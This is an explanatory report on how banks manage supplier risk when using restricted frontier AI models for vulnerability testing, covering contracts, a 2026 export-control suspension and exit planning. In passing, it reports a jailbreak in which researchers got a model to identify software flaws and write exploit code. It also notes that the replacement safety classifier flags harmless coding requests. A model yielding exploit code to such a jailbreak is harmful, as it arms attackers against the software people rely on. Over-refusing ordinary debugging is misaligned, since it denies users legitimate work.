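In the United States, the banking agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party risk covers five stages of a supplier relationship, from planning to termination. On 11 September 2026 the agencies proposed a looser replacement, but the old guidance applies until they adopt a final version, according to National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026)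 reports that they have extended the comment deadline to 16 December. Neither version is binding, but National Law Review's *New Proposed Risk Management Guidance* notes that the agencies could still act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of suppliers.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has been binding since January 2025. It requires certain terms in every contract for technology services and adds stricter ones where the service supports a "critical or important function", meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, its services or its compliance with the law.

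In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, sets out what it expects of a bank's arrangements with suppliers. A separate regime, in force since January 2025, puts duties directly on suppliers that the Treasury has designated as "critical third parties". The bank's own duties are the same whether or not a supplier is designated.

| Duty | US guidance of 2023 | DORA | UK |
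|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Consider a right to audit the supplier | Rights of access, inspection and audit for critical or important functions | The PRA expects access and audit rights in important outsourcing contracts |
| Incidents | Consider requiring notice of breaches | The supplier must help the bank during an incident | Designated suppliers must report serious incidents to regulators and affected firms |
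| Data location | Consider foreign suppliers and subcontractors | The contract names the countries, and the supplier announces changes in advance | The PRA expects the bank to assess the risks of each location |
| Exit | Plan for termination | An exit strategy and a transition period for critical or important functions | The PRA expects an exit plan that also works in an emergency |

The EU also supervises some suppliers directly. Its first list, in November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. A bank that uses a restricted model through one of those clouds therefore has a supervised company between itself and the developer, though that company doesn't control who built the model or how.

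### Where the rules collide with developers' terms

Audit rights are difficult to use with a developer that has thousands of customers. The developer has little reason to let each customer inspect its offices, and a visit wouldn't show a bank much about who can open the bank's prompts. DORA lets a bank agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect the supplier's other customers. Under the American proposal, a bank could decide that other strengths make up for a supplier's refusal to allow site visits or share certain information, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

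In practice, Bank A will probably get an independent audit report, the same kind of evidence that Anthropic accepts from banks. Here too, the report's scope matters, because a report on the developer's public API may not cover the employees who review flagged conversations.

OpenAI's August addendum required the bank to report suspected unauthorised use immediately. Bank A needs a similar promise from the developer, with a limit set in hours, because it has its own reporting deadlines. An American bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious incident has occurred. Under DORA, a European bank must send a first notice of a major incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. But a developer can only report what it has noticed, and in April Anthropic seems to have learned from journalists that outsiders were using Mythos Preview.

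The April group got in through one of Anthropic's own suppliers. Under the American proposal, Bank A wouldn't be expected to examine such a supplier, because it would rely on the developer to supervise its own subcontractors. That is sensible for most subcontractors, but for a restricted model, Bank A should still ask which outside firms can reach the model or its records.

A bank needs to check where its data can be read and processed, as well as where it is stored. A reviewer in another country may be able to open text stored on a server in Frankfurt. If the bank keeps the monitoring record in its own cloud account, the location of that record is easier to establish, but the bank's prompts still go to wherever the model runs.

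The sharpest conflict is over how access ends. DORA calls for notice periods and, for important functions, a transition during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A developer that can suspend access on suspicion offers neither, with good reason, because someone using stolen access could finish an attack during any notice period. Bank A could ask for narrower terms, such as a contact it can reach within an hour of a suspension and continued access to its own past findings.

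The law firm Polsinelli recommends that banks consider contract terms on notice of changes and incidents, audit rights, and liability for errors that harm customers, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations*. By contrast, OpenAI's August indemnity required the bank to pay, without a limit, for misuse of its credentials. A very large bank may be able to negotiate a compromise, but a smaller one may have to accept the terms or do without the model.

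American regulators seem ready to accept that some risk will remain, including where a bank lacks bargaining power. Their proposal recognises this, as National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains. It also lets banks work through a consortium. Eight members of the security group ARC did something similar when they helped Anthropic design its monitoring system. Smaller banks could benefit from a shared assessment of each developer.

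How much of this a bank must do depends on how it classifies the supplier. Losing a restricted model wouldn't stop Bank A's payments, so by that test the developer looks like a minor supplier. But a leak of the bank's unpatched flaws could do far more damage. The two law firms' summaries of the American proposal differ on this point. Morrison Foerster's summary defines a higher-risk relationship by the harm that a disruption could cause, while National Law Review's also mentions attacks and breaches. Bank A should classify the developer by the worse of these outcomes, whichever wording is adopted.

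### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. That Friday, the US government issued an export-control directive restricting access to them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality during a session, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

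The letter didn't detail the security concern, but Anthropic understood that it was about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Wall Street Journal reported that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and US officials had prompted the order, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026).

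Anthropic disagreed that the finding justified a recall. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the demonstration. This account comes from the company under restriction, but it is specific enough for others to check. The government had published no comparable explanation, and one press report linked the order to suspected Chinese access instead.

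| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms |

Fable's users therefore lost access for 19 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The approved US organisations were without Mythos 5 for about two weeks. Other Glasswing members waited longer, and Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on 30 June. An update the next day announced that access to both models was back, but did not specify whether that included every foreign member. Customers who used Fable through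 Amazon, Google or Microsoft had no firm date for regaining access.

Fable also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A bank that resumed using the model on 1 July would have found it somewhat less useful for coding and debugging than on 12 June.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. A supplier's promise of continuous service wouldn't have helped. According to Viswanathan and Wadehra's *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI* (2026), contracts for access to such models typically excuse the developer when a government orders a restriction.

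### An exit plan for Bank A

Suppose that a similar order arrives late on a Friday while Bank A's ten testers are using Mythos. The bank's tasks would fare differently:

| Task | On Friday evening | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers | Continues, if the chatbot uses an unaffected model | Nowhere, but the bank checks that no setting switches it to the newest model |
| Reading code for flaws | Stops | A general model that the testers have already tried on known flaws |
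| Building exploits to confirm flaws | Stops | Another developer's restricted model, if the bank has approval, or testers working by hand |
| Long agent jobs | Stop partway | A fresh start later, since the testers can't trust a half-finished result |
| Checking repairs | Continues | Tests that the bank saved when it found each flaw |
| Investigating a break-in | Loses the model | Staff, with a general model for reading logs and malware |

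Moving to another model takes preparation. Anthropic aims to process applications for Red Team Access within two weeks but currently takes longer, so a bank that applied after the order would get access too late. Bank A should get approval from a second developer beforehand, agree which data that developer may see, and run a small job on its model every month. Greenberg Traurig warns that changing models may require a separate review of customer commitments and data rules.

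A second American developer might face the same restriction. Fortune reported that, in the same month, OpenAI offered its preview of GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved. Some firms kept access to the older Mythos Preview in June, so banks have a reason to leave an earlier model configured when a new one arrives.

An open-weight model running on the bank's own machines is harder for anyone to withdraw. Viswanathan and Wadehra doubt that banks could afford to bring such work in-house. But they are considering banks that use AI for credit decisions and customer complaints, which takes much more computing power than ten testers need. One of the weaker models that repeated the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. An American bank that chose a Chinese model would have to explain that choice because, according to Khaleej Times, regulators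 have been asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology.

The flaws that Bank A has found but not repaired need separate treatment. In this invented case, it has 120 of them on Friday evening. The testers have saved tests that reproduce 80 of them, so repairs to those continue as before. Another 30 look plausible, but nobody has confirmed them. The last ten are recorded only in conversations with the model.

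If the team can confirm two flaws a day by hand, the 30 will take 15 working days. The June suspension covered 12 weekdays, enough for 24. The bank should start with the flaws that could lead to the payments system. It should repair some flaws without confirming them, when the repair is easy and unlikely to break anything. If a repair will take weeks, the testers can reduce the risk, for example by removing an old account's rights or blocking the route to the vulnerable server.

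The ten flaws recorded in conversations may be lost. The developer keeps its 30-day record to detect misuse, so the bank shouldn't count on it as a backup. Testers should copy every finding into the bank's system on the day they get it, with the file, the version of the program and the steps that reproduce the flaw.

No repair deadline should change, because an export order binds the bank and the developer but not a criminal who uses a stolen or different model.

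Bank A also needs to know who its users are, because a future order might let some of them keep access. Greenberg Traurig recommends that companies identify which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates can reach a controlled model, including indirectly through internal tools that call it. Employment law may limit how a bank can ask for this information, so it is better to settle this before an order arrives. Greenberg Traurig also advises keeping a record of when access stopped and which model replaced the controlled one.

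When access returns, the bank should repeat its initial checks, because the safeguards may have changed. It can rehearse the whole plan by turning off the restricted model for a day. Several US banks are already preparing backup plans for when they have to shut down an AI agent, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*.

### Sharing findings with banks that lack access

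For Project Glasswing's first six weeks, a nondisclosure agreement barred members from sharing their Mythos findings outside the programme, which put smaller banks at a disadvantage. Anthropic dropped that limit in May 2026 so that members could warn banks outside the programme, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, which cites Reuters.

News of the change came on 18 May, the same day Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, released a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to make it. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others," he wrote. He gave the example of a large organisation that finds a flaw in a system smaller hospitals or utilities also run. He urged OpenAI to make the same change to Trusted Access for Cyber.

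Anthropic told its partners about the decision in the days before the letter was published, so publication can't have caused it, although Gottheimer may have raised the matter privately.

Confidentiality made sense because each additional person who learns of an unpatched flaw might leak it. Suppose a Glasswing bank finds a flaw in a payments program that 200 small banks also use, and warns them all before a patch exists. If each has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the warning, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). It would be safer for the bank to tell the program's maker first and give the small banks a temporary way to block the attack without sharing the exploit, but a blanket ban would have prevented that too.

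It isn't clear how strict the ban was in practice. Reuters' sources said on 13 May, before news of the change, that large banks were already passing on what they learned, though they may have shared general methods rather than particular flaws. Banks outside the programme also got help from their suppliers. According to S&P Global (2026), eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, but the Dutch bank ING was working with suppliers inside Glasswing to put protective measures in place.

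The change allowed members to share but did not require it. Sharing helps most with common software, where one finding can lead to a patch for everyone, and does little for flaws in a small bank's own code, which no other bank would come across. Many small American banks rent their main systems from a few companies known as core processors. A small bank should ask its core processor whether it has access to a restricted model and how quickly it passes on repairs. American regulators issued a separate statement on core processors in September, which National Law Review interprets as a step towards more direct enforcement against them.

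### What supervisors ask of banks

British authorities published their expectations early. On 15 May the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury told firms to take "active steps" against the risks of frontier AI, and listed five areas, including third-party risk. The statement created no new rules, according to American Banker. Two people told Reuters in October that British supervisors had since encouraged the largest banks to consider recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology.

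In July the European Central Bank gave banks until the end of October to produce plans for defending against AI-enabled attacks, including better backup and recovery. One person familiar with the supervisors' thinking said eurozone banks must also map where they and their suppliers use AI, and show that they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. The same person said significant gaps remained at some firms. Bank A's exit plan would meet part of these requirements.

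The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026), the framework has 16 components, including restrictions on what an AI system may do, records that let a bank reconstruct important actions, and procedures for suspending a system. The OCC says the framework imposes no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) describes its language as largely permissive because it sets out what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Examiners will probably ask about the components anyway, so Bank A should have answers ready.

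Two other federal frameworks were already published or in development when Watson (2026), in *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment*, wrote about them as new in late October. The Treasury published its AI risk framework for financial firms in February, two months before Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards, began work in April on a version of its AI framework for critical infrastructure. It also took comments until 6 October on a draft about testing AI systems. Watson says the Treasury's framework emphasises accountability, transparency and resilience. These are useful headings for a bank's internal policy, but they don't specify who may use a restricted model or what a developer owes the bank.

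On 8 June Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, wrote to the heads of JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. In the letter, published by the House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026), she asked the banks to brief the committee's Democratic staff by 3 July and to answer seven questions in writing before the briefing. Waters signed the letter alone and, as a member of the minority, could not compel the banks to reply.

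Her sixth question was what standards a bank had to meet to join Glasswing, apart from being one of the world's systemically important banks. A full public answer would provide information missing from Anthropic's own descriptions. Her seventh was how the banks were sharing flaws and repairs with other US institutions. Anthropic had removed the contractual obstacle to this three weeks earlier. She also asked what the banks were telling regulators and the industry's information-sharing bodies.

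### The Federal Reserve's own lack of access

The Federal Reserve helped to call the bank chiefs together in April, but had no access to Mythos for at least three months afterwards. ChinaTechNews' *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), which republishes a CNBC report, reports that the Fed's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate on 15 July that he was still asking for access. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. He wanted other institutions to have access too, and wanted it to cover a range of models besides Mythos. The Fed declined to comment, and CNBC could not establish whether it had since gained access.

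CNBC wrote that the Fed's delay left it vulnerable, and questioned whether the Fed could begin work on its weaknesses without Mythos. That doubt seems too strong, because general models can already find many flaws and the Fed could repair common software once other organisations reported problems in it. But the Fed would have lacked the strongest tool for checking its own code while the banks it supervises were using that tool on theirs.

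Warsh's argument was about protecting systems, but access would also help with supervision. If Bank A reports that Mythos found 40 flaws in its payments program and that the bank has repaired them all, an examiner without the model can inspect the repairs but can't independently repeat the search. He could ask the testers to repeat it in front of him on an old copy of the program, to see whether it finds the same 40 flaws and whether the bank left any off its list.
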